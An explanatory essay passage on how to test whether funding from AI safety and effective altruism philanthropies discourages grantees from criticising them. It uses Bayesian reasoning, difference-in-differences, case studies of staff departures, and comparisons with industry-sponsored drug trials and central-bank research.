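odds afterwards = odds before × (probability under chilling ÷ probability under agreement).

The numbers in this example are invented. A reader of the records starts at even odds between two claims, that fear explains much of the silence (chilling) and that genuine agreement explains nearly all of it (agreement). She then finds that people become franker after leaving funded roles. She thinks this had a probability of 0.6 under chilling and 0.3 under agreement, since even under agreement some people would be franker after leaving just because they had more time. The ratio is 2, so her odds move to 2 to 1 in favour of chilling.

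Next she finds a gap between funded and unfunded positions, which has a probability of 0.75 under chilling and 0.5 under agreement. The ratio is 1.5, so the odds of chilling rise to 3 to 1. Under chilling, this gap is more likely than frankness after exit, but it is weaker evidence because agreement often produces a gap too.

Finally, she finds that silence is more common on funder-sensitive topics. She gave this a probability of 0.6 under chilling and 0.2 under agreement, so it triples the odds of chilling to 9 to 1, or 90 per cent. A reader who began at 4 to 1 against chilling and accepted all her ratios would end at 2.25 to 1 in favour, or 69 per cent.

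Suppose instead that she looks for topic-tracking silence and doesn't find it. The probability of that result is 0.4 under chilling and 0.8 under agreement, so the ratio is one half. Her three results together give odds of 1.5 to 1 for chilling, or 60 per cent. If she had never looked, the odds would have stayed at 3 to 1, or 75 per cent, because a record that nobody has examined is not evidence for either side.

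### When several reports have one source

The ratios can be multiplied only if each observation adds information that the others don't contain. Suppose one former grantee supplies both the evidence for frankness after exit, by describing what she now feels able to say, and the evidence for topic-tracking silence, by listing the subjects she used to avoid. Once the reader has counted her list, her new frankness adds nothing. Removing its factor of 2 lowers the odds from 9:1 to 4.5:1, a probability of 82 per cent.

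The philosopher Alvin Goldman works out the general problem. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how far a layperson should trust a view because many experts share it. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, but their agreement gives an outsider no further reason to accept his view. For two people X and Y who both believe a claim *H*, the likelihood ratio is

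[P(X believes *H* | *H* true) × P(Y believes *H* | X does, *H* true)] ÷ [P(X believes *H* | *H* false) × P(Y believes *H* | X does, *H* false)].

If Y follows X blindly, both terms for Y equal 1 and cancel out, leaving only the ratio for X. Goldman makes the same point about rumours, which don't become more credible just because more people have heard them.

Most witnesses fall somewhere between a blind follower and an independent observer. When Moskovitz conceded that his decisions had a chilling effect, he was deferring to Habryka's impression, so their two statements are weaker evidence than two separate observations. They are still stronger evidence than one observation, because Moskovitz knew a good deal about his own decisions and could have rejected the claim.

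*Doing EA Better*, a pseudonymous critique that blamed funding for much of the effective altruism movement's silence, had about ten contributors. They wrote that each of them had reached most of their criticisms independently before learning in conversation that others agreed. Their agreement is therefore better evidence that the criticisms occur to people than agreement among ten readers of the same essay would be. But their belief that criticism is dangerous may still come from the same few stories. They doubted funders' assurances partly because of what happened to Cremer and Kemp, whose case is also cited separately as evidence. The contributors also said they had seen most of what they described on several independent occasions. Those reports would be stronger evidence if they could give the details without exposing themselves.

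The other side has a similar weakness, since Muehlhauser is the main witness outsiders have to his "hundreds" of funded dissenters.

A repeated rumour can be good evidence of what researchers expect from a funder even when it is poor evidence of how the funder behaves. If twenty researchers have heard that a funder dropped someone for criticising it, and all twenty heard it from the same person, their accounts amount to one report of retaliation. But all twenty have reason to be careful, and chilling depends on what people expect.

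### Why missing examples do not support chilling

When a reader challenged *Doing EA Better*, its contributors, who share the forum account ConcernedEAs, replied that there are few examples because fear keeps critiques from appearing.

This explains how chilling could be common when nobody can point to many examples, but it doesn't make chilling more probable. The shortage of examples would support chilling only if genuine agreement predicted more of them. Genuine agreement predicts the shortage even more strongly than chilling does, because a field in which nobody suppresses anything has no examples to find.

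Yudkowsky discusses a case of the same mistake in *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*. In February 1942 the California politician Earl Warren testified before a congressional hearing about the supposed threat from Japanese Americans. When a questioner pointed out that they had committed no sabotage, Warren answered that this was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", because it suggested that they were waiting to strike together. Yudkowsky accepts that a secret organisation might delay its sabotage, but the absence of sabotage is still more likely if there is no such organisation.

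His argument rests on a rule of probability. A person's current confidence in a claim is a weighted average of the confidence she would have after finding a piece of evidence and the confidence she would have after failing to find it. If one outcome would raise her confidence, the other must lower it. So if seeing a suppressed paper would make her more confident of chilling, a search that finds none must make her at least slightly less confident.

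A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay explained why Warren's reasoning can feel right. With more than two possibilities, the absence of sabotage is evidence for a disciplined conspiracy over a disorganised one, though it is also evidence for no conspiracy over either. The same applies to silence about funders. Suppose that severe chilling, mild chilling and genuine agreement each start with a probability of one third, and that the chance of finding no examples is 0.8 under severe chilling, 0.5 under mild chilling (where people grumble and stories get out) and 0.95 under agreement. After a search finds nothing, the probability of severe chilling rises to 36 per cent, that of mild chilling falls to 22 per cent and that of agreement rises to 42 per cent. Someone already convinced that there is chilling would be right to conclude that it is probably severe, but the total probability of chilling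 has dropped from 67 to 58 per cent.

Even in a contented field, someone will eventually think a funder has handled something badly and say so. If hundreds of grantees produced no public criticism of a funder in ten years, chilling would therefore be a better explanation than agreement. But that argument is about missing criticism, and the reader asked for examples of suppressed criticism. Coefficient Giving has also received some public criticism.

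Treating the shortage of examples as a refutation would also be wrong. An opinion article, Deseret News' *The Surveillance State’s First Amendment Problem is No Longer Theoretical* (2026), argues that American courts have made a similar mistake about government surveillance. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a case brought by lawyers, journalists and human rights organisations because they couldn't prove that the National Security Agency was collecting their communications. According to the article, the design of the surveillance made such proof impossible. When nobody could have supplied an example even if the claim were true, the lack of one is no evidence either way.

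### What suppressed work would leave behind

Research is harder to hide than a surveillance programme because several people usually see a paper before anyone abandons it, and it leaves dated drafts. A co-author may have removed her name, or a reviewer may have written to advise against publication.

These traces differ in what they can establish. The unpublished draft by Ines, the invented grantee, would prove that she held a critical view, but not why she put it away. A co-author might withdraw out of fear, or because she thinks the argument is bad. A reviewer's message that mentions funders is more informative because it records a reason at the time, before anyone was trying to win a public dispute. But it is evidence only of what the reviewer believed about the funders, who may have had no objection to the paper.

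*Doing EA Better* describes two possible signs of funder-induced silence. The first is an article entered in a contest for criticism of effective altruism. It warned about conflicts of interest and about taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, and its author used a pseudonym for fear of damaging their career. The second is a comment that made a similar case against Bankman-Fried. Readers voted it down heavily, and its author eventually deleted it. The deletion is weak evidence about funding because a hostile reception is enough to explain it. The pseudonym is better evidence because the author gave a reason for it, though careers can suffer in ways unrelated to grants.

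ConcernedEAs also cited their own post as an example. The reader who had challenged them thought this was self-fulfilling, because they had chosen to write under a pseudonym and then used it as evidence that critics need one. The objection is fair if the claim is that funders punish critics. It has less force against the claim that critics are afraid, since people who hide their names probably do expect some harm. But the post was still published, so it is an example of fear changing how people criticise without preventing the criticism.

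How much an unsuccessful search shows depends on how many abandoned critiques there were to find and how likely each was to become known. If researchers had abandoned thirty critiques out of fear, and each had a 10 per cent chance of becoming known, the chance that all thirty would stay hidden would be only about 4 per cent. With five abandoned critiques, it would be 59 per cent. If the same fear also stopped people from talking about what they had abandoned, so that each critique had only a 2 per cent chance of becoming known, the chance that all thirty would stay hidden would be 55 per cent. Finding nothing would therefore be strong evidence only against chilling that is frequent and that people are willing to discuss afterwards.

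### Reading records instead of asking people

Asking researchers whether they are afraid may produce misleading answers. A researcher who has kept quiet out of fear may deny it if she suspects that the survey isn't anonymous. A former grantee who is angry about a refusal may remember more fear than she felt. Someone who agrees with her funder may sincerely say that she would speak up if she disagreed, without ever having had to do it. And a researcher who admits to being afraid may be afraid of something other than her funder. Calvert (2025) lists legal sanctions, lost jobs, social ostracism and violence among the consequences that make people censor themselves, in *Fear of Speaking Out Online*.

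Posts, papers and comments that people wrote for their own reasons avoid several of these difficulties. The writers weren't answering a question about chilling, so they had no reason to fit what they wrote to a theory of it. The texts are also dated, so researchers can compare what the same person wrote before and after her funding changed, and others can check the comparison. Their main drawback is that they seldom reveal motives. A record can show that someone stopped criticising a funder in the year she applied for its money, but she may be the only person who knows why.

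*Measuring the Chilling Effect* (Canes-Wrone and Dorf, 2015) shows how much can be learned from records without asking anyone about their motives. It tests whether laws deter people from doing things the laws still allow, as American courts assume happens with speech. A direct test required data on the amount or quality of speech before and after a law took effect, which the researchers could not find. They studied abortion instead, because they had more than two decades of figures from different states.

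Some states ban abortions late in pregnancy. Canes-Wrone and Dorf reasoned that if these bans had no chilling effect, legal abortions in the month or so before the cut-off should stay about as common, or become somewhat more common as some patients had the procedure sooner. Instead, they became less common in states with such bans. The drop remained after the researchers controlled for the number of abortion providers and public opinion. It also lasted beyond the year in which a law passed and did not occur when bills failed, which suggests that the law caused it rather than the publicity.

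A study of funders could also look just outside the forbidden area. When Good Ventures stops paying for a cause, its grantees will do less work on it simply because they have lost the funding. Chilling would be easier to see in what they say about related subjects that the foundation still supports. Those subjects would be harder to identify than in a study of a law, which specifies where its ban begins. Good Ventures did not list all the causes it was leaving, so researchers would have to decide which subjects count as related.

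Counting critical posts could also miss changes in how people criticise. Suneal Bedi, a legal scholar, tested the effect of speech restrictions and found that they had little to no effect on the content of what people said, and at most changed its style or tone. This is a reason to doubt that people give up their opinions easily, although a restriction on speech is a different threat from the loss of a salary. *Doing EA Better* also describes critics who change their tone, either by pretending to be very deferential or by asking questions that raise a criticism without stating it. A simple count would include the deferential criticism as ordinary dissent and probably miss the questions.

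### Fixing the predictions first

Anyone who reads the records before deciding what each account predicts can make either one fit. If a researcher leaves a funded role and then criticises her old funder, a believer in chilling will say that she is finally free to speak. If she says nothing, he can suggest that she hopes to apply again. A believer in genuine agreement can take a grantee's criticism as evidence that the funder is tolerant, and a lack of criticism as evidence that she is content. As Yudkowsky points out, an explanation that accounts equally well for every outcome gives no indication of which one to expect.

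Writing the probabilities down beforehand removes this freedom, because they determine how much either outcome should change the odds. In the illustrative example, frankness after exit had a probability of 0.6 under chilling and 0.3 under agreement, so observing it would double the odds of chilling. Continued silence has probabilities of 0.4 and 0.7, a ratio of 0.57, which would lower even odds to a 36 per cent chance of chilling.

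Researchers also have to decide in advance which departures to include, how many months to compare, what counts as criticism of a funder and which topics are funder-sensitive. The safest choice for departures is to include everyone who left during a given period, because the people who made news by leaving are likely to be the outspoken ones. The people who classify the posts should preferably not know who was funding each author. Without these decisions, there are many ways to divide the material, and some will show a pattern by chance. If twenty independent comparisons each have a 5 per cent chance of producing a false pattern, the chance that at least one does is 64 per cent.

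Habryka, Muehlhauser and *Doing EA Better* based their views partly on events they had seen or heard about, and the predictions in the table draw on those views. Those events can illustrate the predictions but can't test them. A test needs departures, posts and private remarks that played no part in forming the predictions.

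## Whether people speak more frankly once the funding ends

Suppose that researchers who leave funded roles make an average of one critical statement about their old funder in the year before they go and four in the year after. It looks as though leaving freed them to speak. But the funder may have done something unpopular in the meantime, and researchers who kept their grants would have seen it too. If comparable stayers went from one critical statement to two over the same period, the year's events probably account for one of the leavers' three extra statements. Two are left over:

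(4 − 1) − (2 − 1) = 2.

This calculation is a *difference in differences*, the change in a group affected by an event minus the change over the same period in a comparable unaffected group. It assumes that the leavers, had they stayed, would have changed as much as the stayers did. The assumption fails if people leave because they have already turned against the funder. Counts of criticism from several earlier years help, since leaving can't explain a rise that began long before the departure. The "before" period should end some months before the departure, because a person with another job lined up may already speak as frankly as someone who has left.

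Stayers can also distort the result. When a funder abruptly drops some of its grantees, the others may become more careful. If fear had kept the stayers' average at one instead of letting it rise to two, the excess would have been three instead of two, even though the leavers had said the same things. A study should therefore report the change in each group as well as the difference between them.

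People may also publish more criticism after their funding ends just because they have more time to write. Suppose someone published 20 posts in her last funded year, one of them critical, and 40 the next year, four of them critical. At her old rate, two of the 40 would have been critical, so having more time explains one of the three extra critical posts.

Single cases are weak evidence even without these problems. If someone makes five critical statements over two years and her willingness to speak never changes, there is a 19 per cent chance that at least four fall in the second year. The same pattern averaged over fifty leavers would be hard to attribute to chance.

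The clearest test is a researcher who leaves by choice for a secure salary from an unconnected source, such as a permanent university post. She no longer has a financial reason for silence, and leaving hasn't given her a grievance. A researcher whose funder drops her has no grant left to protect, but she does have a grievance and may hope to apply again. One who moves to another organisation with the same funder has as much reason for caution as before.

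Because clean cases are rare, it helps to check what people say after leaving. Money would settle a complaint that the funder should have renewed the writer's own grant, but not a complaint about how the funder treats all applicants. A private record from before the funding ended is even more useful. If Ines, the invented grantee, loses her grant and then publishes a draft she wrote a year before, the refusal can't have created her opinion. If she had already stated the same view *publicly*, that would suggest she had not been silent in the first place.

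### Organisations that lost their funding

Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied the US Congress for binding AI safety laws. In spring 2025, he wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that CAIP would have to close unless it found more money within 30 days. He announced a series of six posts (eventually seven). The next few would argue that donors should spend more on advocacy and less on research, and he left the "institutional problems" behind the funding shortage for the last.

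By the time that last post appeared in June, CAIP could not pay any of its staff. Green-Lowe called it "outrageous" that funders neither published formal criteria nor explained their decisions in detail. He had looked up the careers of the AI safety grantmakers at five funders, including Open Philanthropy and SFF, and found none who had made grants at a conventional foundation. He also published the refusals he had received from Open Philanthropy and Longview.

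The order of the posts is only slight evidence of chilling. A writer who feared losing funding would appeal for money first and criticise once he had little left to lose. But the order also suits the argument, since a writer has to show that advocacy is short of money before asking why. And Green-Lowe said in his first post that the criticism was coming, when a donor could still have rescued CAIP.

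His earlier remarks don't settle the matter. In the first post he called the press's interest in who paid for AI safety "unhealthy", and was pleased that journalists had moved on to CAIP's proposals. He was talking about the press, not grantmakers, but the remark shows why the head of an advocacy group might prefer to keep funders out of the news even if he didn't fear them. In private, he seems to have largely asked funders questions. He repeatedly asked a grant manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, who had also worked at CAIP, why CAIP was not a priority. He could have asked this whether or not he already thought the grantmaking process was unsound.

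His previous work is a better indication of what he believed. For five years he had helped run grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 American counties. Judges scored each application against a written rubric, and everyone could see the results. Someone with that background would probably have found AI safety grantmaking too informal even if funders had been generous to him.

Most of Green-Lowe's criticism also applies to people other than himself. The lack of scoring criteria affects every applicant, and readers can check his estimate that AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, whatever they think of CAIP. The funders had answers to some of this. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund told him that no functional fund in the world had formalised its criteria, and Green-Lowe responded with examples of foundations that publish scoring rubrics. When Open Philanthropy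 refused CAIP funding, it mentioned doubts about CAIP's "political aptitudes" and an especially high bar for lobbying groups, which donors can't support as tax-efficiently as ordinary charities. Green-Lowe objected that it gave no scores or benchmarks, so he couldn't tell how far short CAIP had fallen.

Another former CAIP staff member later wrote a milder account. Several people who knew the funders had convinced this writer that CAIP's own mistakes, above all hiring too quickly, mattered more than the writer had believed. The writer still thought that funders set the bar for advocacy too high, and thanked SFF for backing CAIP more than once. Both writers had lost the same employer, so the loss of funding alone can't explain why one was so much harsher. The milder writer hoped to help start a successor organisation, which is a reason for tact, but may simply have found the funders' side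 persuasive.

Green-Lowe had not entirely left either. He offered to return full-time if money became available, and he sent his final post to the five funders a week before publishing it so that they could correct errors. He was criticising people who might still pay him. This counts against the idea that people never dare to criticise a funder they could gain from. By then, though, he risked losing only a remote chance of money, whereas a few months earlier he had been trying to save a whole organisation.

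Apart Research, a nonprofit that was still operating and urgently raising money, had written that it was "somewhat unlucky with the depth of grant reviews" at Open Philanthropy. In his post, Green-Lowe took this as a very polite way of saying that Apart didn't know why it wasn't getting more money. If he was right, two organisations had much the same complaint, and the one that could still win a grant expressed it more gently. But Apart may have meant exactly what it wrote. The comparison deserves a larger study, which could take every applicant a funder refused in a given year and compare the language of those still applying with the language of those who had stopped, to see whether hope of a grant makes people more polite.

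Oliver Habryka's case is harder to interpret. His long comment on the funder's caution, his replies to Muehlhauser and his podcast interview all came after the 2024 exits that, by his account, cost Lightcone its Open Philanthropy money. Most of what he says concerns the whole field and would still apply if Lightcone had kept its grant.

But the funder changed at about the same time as his funding did. The concern about reputation that Habryka complains of was recent, so he could not have objected to it in 2021, however free he felt. His criticism would therefore have increased after the exits on either account. A fairer comparison would exclude his comments about the exits and count what he said, before and after them, about matters that existed throughout, such as Open Philanthropy's old grant to OpenAI or its dominance of the field. It would also need heads of other organisations who saw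 the same policy change but kept their funding. Lightcone's correspondence with Open Philanthropy from the years it was funded could show which of his complaints he already had.

### Staff who left the largest funder

A foundation also funds its own employees, who know much more than its grantees about how it makes decisions. But employees owe their colleagues a discretion that grantees don't. Coefficient Giving reported that it took on "an almost totally new leadership team" in 2025, so there may be enough leadership changes for a systematic study. The individual departures on public record are mostly poor tests of funder-induced silence.

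Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, left in 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. He explained that he no longer did much grantmaking but that people could easily think he did, and that philanthropy involved "particular power dynamics that I'd like to move away from". He also mentioned that he was married to the president of a major AI company. The power was mostly his own, since people who hope for grants may be guarded with anyone they think helps award them, and leaving made it clearer that he didn't. He was a senior insider acknowledging that a funder's position affects its relationships, though he didn't say that it had stopped anyone from criticising. His departure is a poor test of whether his own speech changed, because he stayed on the board, at least for the time being, and said that Open Philanthropy did the best philanthropy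 in the world.

Joe Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy for almost seven years, writing about risks from advanced AI, before he moved to Anthropic in November 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he warmly thanked his old employer for the freedom it had given him. "Open Phil has many flaws," he wrote, but he named none of them and went on to call it "a truly rare degree of good". He had shown the post to the communications staff of both organisations before publishing it.

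The same post is blunt about Anthropic, which was about to start paying him. Carlsmith wrote that the company had a serious chance of causing human extinction or playing an important part in it, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He said it had been bad for Anthropic to have secret non-disparagement agreements, which it has since abandoned, and discussed complaints that it had weakened its safety commitments. He might need a grant from Open Philanthropy some day, but if worries about money had determined what he said, we would expect him to have been gentler with his future employer than with his former one. He was more likely reticent about Open Philanthropy out of gratitude, and because his readers mainly wanted to know why he was joining an AI company. The communications staff may also have asked for changes, but his remarks about Anthropic suggest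 that any such requests had limited effect.

Two of his former colleagues had already moved to research nonprofits, Tom Davidson to Forethought in early 2025 and Lukas Finnveden to Redwood Research that summer. Redwood received a large grant from Coefficient Giving in November, so Finnveden's new employer depended heavily on his old one. If he became no more critical after the move, that would be weak evidence of agreement, since he still had an indirect financial reason to be careful.

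Ajeya Cotra comes closest to a clean case. She led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on technical AI safety in 2024 and now works at METR, where, according to METR's *Ajeya Cotra*, she assesses the risk of people losing control of advanced AI. METR had mostly avoided Open Philanthropy's money, so her new salary should depend much less on the funder than Finnveden's does.

She was already frank before she left. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, she said she had felt lonely running the programme because the remaining leaders had too little time and knowledge of AI to argue with her about its direction. She thought the openness and exacting honesty she had loved in effective altruism had been eroding for years. She also said that Open Philanthropy had once planned to publish the grants it turned down and its reasons, but had given up the plan. When she recorded the interview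 in 2025, she was a senior adviser to the funder, although she was also in the middle of a trial period at METR.

Someone who speaks this freely while on the payroll has little room to become franker after leaving. The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* (2026), a rebroadcast of the interview, notes that in early March, about two weeks after the interview first appeared, she published an article on how she had underestimated AI's capabilities, a subject she had worked on for years at Open Philanthropy. One article is far too little for a comparison, but it gives no sign that she had been waiting to attack her old employer.

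Unhappiness at work could also mislead a study of people who leave. Cotra said that the decline in transparency bothered her, but that such things bothered her much more when her immediate working environment was hard. She had been happier in 2025, under a new manager. A person who leaves an unhappy job may therefore criticise it more because she is unhappy, even if her fears haven't changed. To detect this, researchers could compare people who left after a bad year with people who had an equally bad year and stayed.

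Another of her remarks suggests a motive for silence that would remain after the funding ended. "We have to be a lot more risk averse than many of our grantees," she said of the funder, because a large number of useful projects would struggle to find money if it went down. Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that some people were looking for things Open Philanthropy had published that could embarrass it. A grantee might hold back criticism to avoid giving the funder's opponents material. That grantee would probably stay just as quiet after moving to a permanent university post, and the difference in differences would be zero even though she had disagreed all along. So an absence of new criticism from leavers is evidence against fear of losing money, but weaker evidence that they agreed. Private messages from their funded years could show whether they agreed or were protecting the funder.

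### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund had quickly become one of the main sources of money for AI safety, but it ended when FTX collapsed in November 2022. Cotra recalled "hundreds and hundreds of people" whose promised grants would not arrive, or who worried that they would have to return the money.

This case is useful for testing whether funding silences people because the grantees lost their money for reasons unrelated to their opinions. The fund did not choose whom to drop, and no grantee had left in protest or failed a review.

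The collapse of FTX ended its grants, but it also gave everyone a new reason to criticise. Before November 2022 almost nobody knew that FTX was misusing its customers' money, so few people could have made that complaint, however frank they were. Afterwards, people who had never received money from Sam Bankman-Fried, its founder, could denounce him as readily as those who had. If critical statements about him rose from an average of one to nine among former grantees, and from one to eight among comparable researchers without his money, the scandal would explain seven of the grantees' eight additional statements. Even the remaining one might come from a feeling of betrayal. Grantees who feared a legal demand to return their money, however, had a new reason to say nothing.

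A better study would look only at criticism that people could have made earlier, such as the danger of relying on a single cryptocurrency billionaire. Some people did. In *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), published two months after FTX collapsed, Carla Zoe Cremer quoted what she had said on a podcast the previous May, that effective altruism had "a great hunger for and blindness to power". She did not know then about the trading that brought FTX down, so her view did not come from hindsight. But she had already expressed it publicly, so it isn't evidence that funding had kept her quiet. To find people who were silent out of fear, a researcher would have to look for the same worry in grantees' private messages from before November 2022, then check which of them repeated it openly afterwards.

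The collapse also made many of these people more dependent on another funder. Open Philanthropy put out an emergency call for proposals from people who had lost FTX money, and Cotra made about 50 grants in roughly six weeks. A researcher who applied could say what she liked about Bankman-Fried, but she now needed Open Philanthropy's money. A study that counted criticism of funders in general might find no change, because she had become franker about one funder and more guarded about the other.

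Counting the two separately would make this a useful test. If fear of losing money matters, the stranded grantees' criticism of Open Philanthropy should have fallen that winter relative to criticism from comparable people with secure incomes. Gratitude to a rescuer could produce the same drop, but fear of losing the grant is more likely than gratitude to end when the grant comes up for renewal or its holder finds another income.

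### Departures from AI companies

Restraint is much easier to see among people who leave AI companies, because some of it is in writing. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. When the terms became public that May, OpenAI apologised and released most former employees from the promise.

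That release would allow a better test than any of the departures from Open Philanthropy. The former employees had already left, so neither their jobs nor their knowledge of the company changed on the day OpenAI released them. If those who had signed then became more critical than those who had left without signing, the most plausible explanation would be that the promise had kept them quiet. Publicity could still affect what people said, as it did with FTX, but it would have reached both groups.

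Employers can restrain people without threatening them. Miles Brundage, who worked on OpenAI's readiness for very advanced AI, left in October 2024 partly because he wanted to publish more freely. He thought some limits on publication were reasonable in industry and had helped write OpenAI's policies, but the constraints had become too much for him. A policy researcher who had worked closely with him left soon afterwards. She told colleagues she was "unsettled by some of the shifts" of the past year and encouraged them to "try to say true things even if they are inconvenient".

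In February 2026 two more researchers announced their resignations within days of each other. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that Zoë Hitzig announced her departure from OpenAI in a New York Times essay, citing "deep reservations" about its advertising strategy and ChatGPT's potential for manipulating users. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, posted a letter warning of a world in peril. He said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but didn't specify why he was leaving. Hitzig's criticism is specific enough that a reader can look for the same criticism in what she wrote or said while at OpenAI. Sharma may have been vague because of a duty of confidentiality, kindness to his colleagues or mainly personal reasons for leaving.

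Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith agreed to get the company's approval for public writing about his work there. He could write freely about everything else, including AI, as long as he made clear that he spoke only for himself and kept the communications staff informally updated. He still expected some friction from social pressure, confidential information and being busy. Because the terms are this specific, an outsider can compare his writing with them. If he went quiet on a subject that the agreement left open, the agreement could not be the reason.

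People can tell that a contract is restraining someone only if they know it exists, and Anthropic's old non-disparagement agreements were secret. Some researchers now try to solve this by declaring what they have signed. In 2026 a researcher who had worked at METR published a list of opinions and added that they had signed no non-disparagement agreements, and none that they couldn't mention. They called this a canary, a statement whose later disappearance would warn readers that something had changed, though they weren't sure that canaries work. A grantee can't give readers the same assurance, because she can truthfully declare that her funder has never asked her to keep quiet and still be keeping quiet in the hope of a renewal.

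Resignations from AI companies are poor evidence about philanthropic funders. They show that people in AI safety sometimes withhold criticism of an institution while it pays them and voice it when they leave, which makes it more believable that funding discourages criticism. But a foundation's grantee has no shares or commercial secrets to protect, so she could be much freer to speak than former company employees were. She could also be less free in one respect, since a researcher who falls out with OpenAI can look for work at a rival company, while a grantee who falls out with Coefficient Giving has upset the source of more than half the field's philanthropic money.

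Many people who leave companies need a new income. If a researcher resigns from OpenAI and joins a nonprofit that Coefficient Giving supports, she may criticize OpenAI more, but she also has a new reason to be careful about criticizing Coefficient Giving. A study of whether people speak more frankly after leaving would have to record both where each person worked before and where they went next.

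## Whether funded and unfunded researchers hold different positions

Few people leave a funded role cleanly enough to study, but anyone can compare researchers who have grants with researchers who don't. Suppose 200 people apply to a funder that opposes pausing AI development, and half of them favour a pause. The funder mildly prefers applicants who share its view, so it accepts 60 of the 100 opponents and 40 of the 100 supporters. A survey would find that 40 per cent of the funded researchers favour a pause, against 60 per cent of those the funder turned down, even though nobody had changed or hidden an opinion.

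Self-selection can widen the gap between funded and unfunded researchers before anyone applies for a grant. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 conference papers on AI safety or on AI ethics, which concentrates on present harms such as bias. About 83 per cent of collaborations were between researchers in the same field. They recorded topics and co-authors but not funding. A study comparing Coefficient Giving's grantees with academics in general would be comparing mostly safety researchers with a group that includes many ethics researchers, and the two groups would disagree about a good deal regardless of who funded them.

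A better study would compare what the same researcher wrote before and after her funding began. Suppose Ines, the invented grantee, argued for a pause in ten posts before her first grant and in none afterwards. Funder selection would be a poor explanation for the change, because the funder chose her while she was still arguing for a pause. But her new colleagues may have persuaded her, or the grant may have moved her on to other work. She may also have become careful as soon as she thought of applying, so the comparison has to start before then.

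It would also help to know whether the gap grows with dependence on one funder. Someone who gets 90 per cent of her budget from a single foundation has more to lose than someone who gets 10 per cent. But funders may give most to the people they most agree with, so this comparison works best when dependence changes for a reason unrelated to the researcher's views, such as another donor's bankruptcy.

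Fear of a funder should affect grantees' stated opinions most on questions where the funder has a strong view. Grantees might differ from other researchers about pausing AI, for example, but agree with them about a technical question on which the funder has no view. That pattern would make fear more likely, but selection could produce a similar one, since a funder chooses people for their views on the things it cares about. Comparing grantees' anonymous and public answers separates the two explanations better, since a researcher chosen for her sincere opinions should give the same answers in both.

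### Sponsored trials and central-bank economists

Medical researchers have studied gaps of this kind for decades. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* points out that they have an advantage because most clinical trial reports name their sponsors, which makes the trials easy to sort by funder.

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, drew on 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 other studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would.

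Bad methods don't seem to explain the overall gap between sponsored and unsponsored studies. The reviewers found no difference between the two groups on most of the standard checks, and the sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means hiding who received which treatment. The gap alone can't separate the effect of pressure from that of selection, since a company may pay for a trial because it expects its drug to do well. But the conclusions of the sponsored studies also matched their own results less often. Selection explains this mismatch less easily than it explains the overall gap, because choosing a promising drug should improve the results as well as the conclusions.

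Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, removed much of that difficulty by comparing psychiatric trials that tested the same drugs against each other under different sponsors. For example, ScienceBlog reports that Effexor, an antidepressant made by Wyeth, did better than Prozac in 12 of 14 trials funded only by Wyeth, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Across the trials studied, according to Drug Discovery News, researchers reported a drug to be 49 per cent more effective when its manufacturer or marketer sponsored the trial.

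Oostrom found that publication bias was an important part of the explanation, meaning unfavourable trials were less likely to be published. This is a form of silence, and it can distort a literature even if every published trial is reported honestly. But a company can decide not to publish a trial without anyone on the research team being afraid, so although the study's design rules out the choice of drugs as an explanation, it doesn't show that researchers held anything back.

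*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* also provides a rough test of dependence. Of 303 trials with only industry money, 92 per cent favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80 per cent of 106 trials that combined industry money with other sources. Pressure from sponsors would produce this pattern, but so would a habit among companies of sharing the cost of trials that looked less likely to succeed.

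Economists at central banks are more like a foundation's grantees, because they publish opinions on a policy chosen by the institution that pays them. Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues (2021), in *Fifty shades of QE*, gathered 54 studies of quantitative easing (QE) and similar policies. In QE, a central bank buys large amounts of bonds to stimulate the economy. Teams made up entirely of central-bank staff estimated a peak effect on output 0.72 percentage points higher than teams of academics did, a large difference given an average estimate of 1.57 per cent. All the central-bank papers found a statistically significant effect on output, but only half of the academic papers did.

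The size of the gap is in dispute. Weale and Wieladek (2023), in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, reanalysed the data with methods that give less weight to extreme estimates. The gap shrank by more than half, and they could no longer rule out that the two groups reported the same effects. Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues (2023) replied, in a second *Fifty shades of QE*, that there was no reason to discount the extreme estimates, which came from credible and often influential papers. They found a positive gap across the range of estimates, from 0.77 percentage points near the bottom to 1.87 near the top for the peak effect on output, but most of these gaps were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

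Weale had helped set interest rates at the Bank of England, so he took the side that the original study's findings might lead one to expect. But Fabo and Jančoková also worked at central banks. The European Central Bank published their 2021 study in its own working paper series, so central-bank staff can evidently publish unflattering findings about central banks.

The 2021 study also looked for signs of pressure. Estimates were usually larger when every author worked at a central bank than when the team included academics. Central-bank authors who reported larger effects on output also later got better promotions. An estimate one standard deviation higher was associated with a gain of about 0.6 of a rank, where one rank is the step from economist to senior economist. That result is based on only 33 cases and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers added authors with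 no recorded career change.

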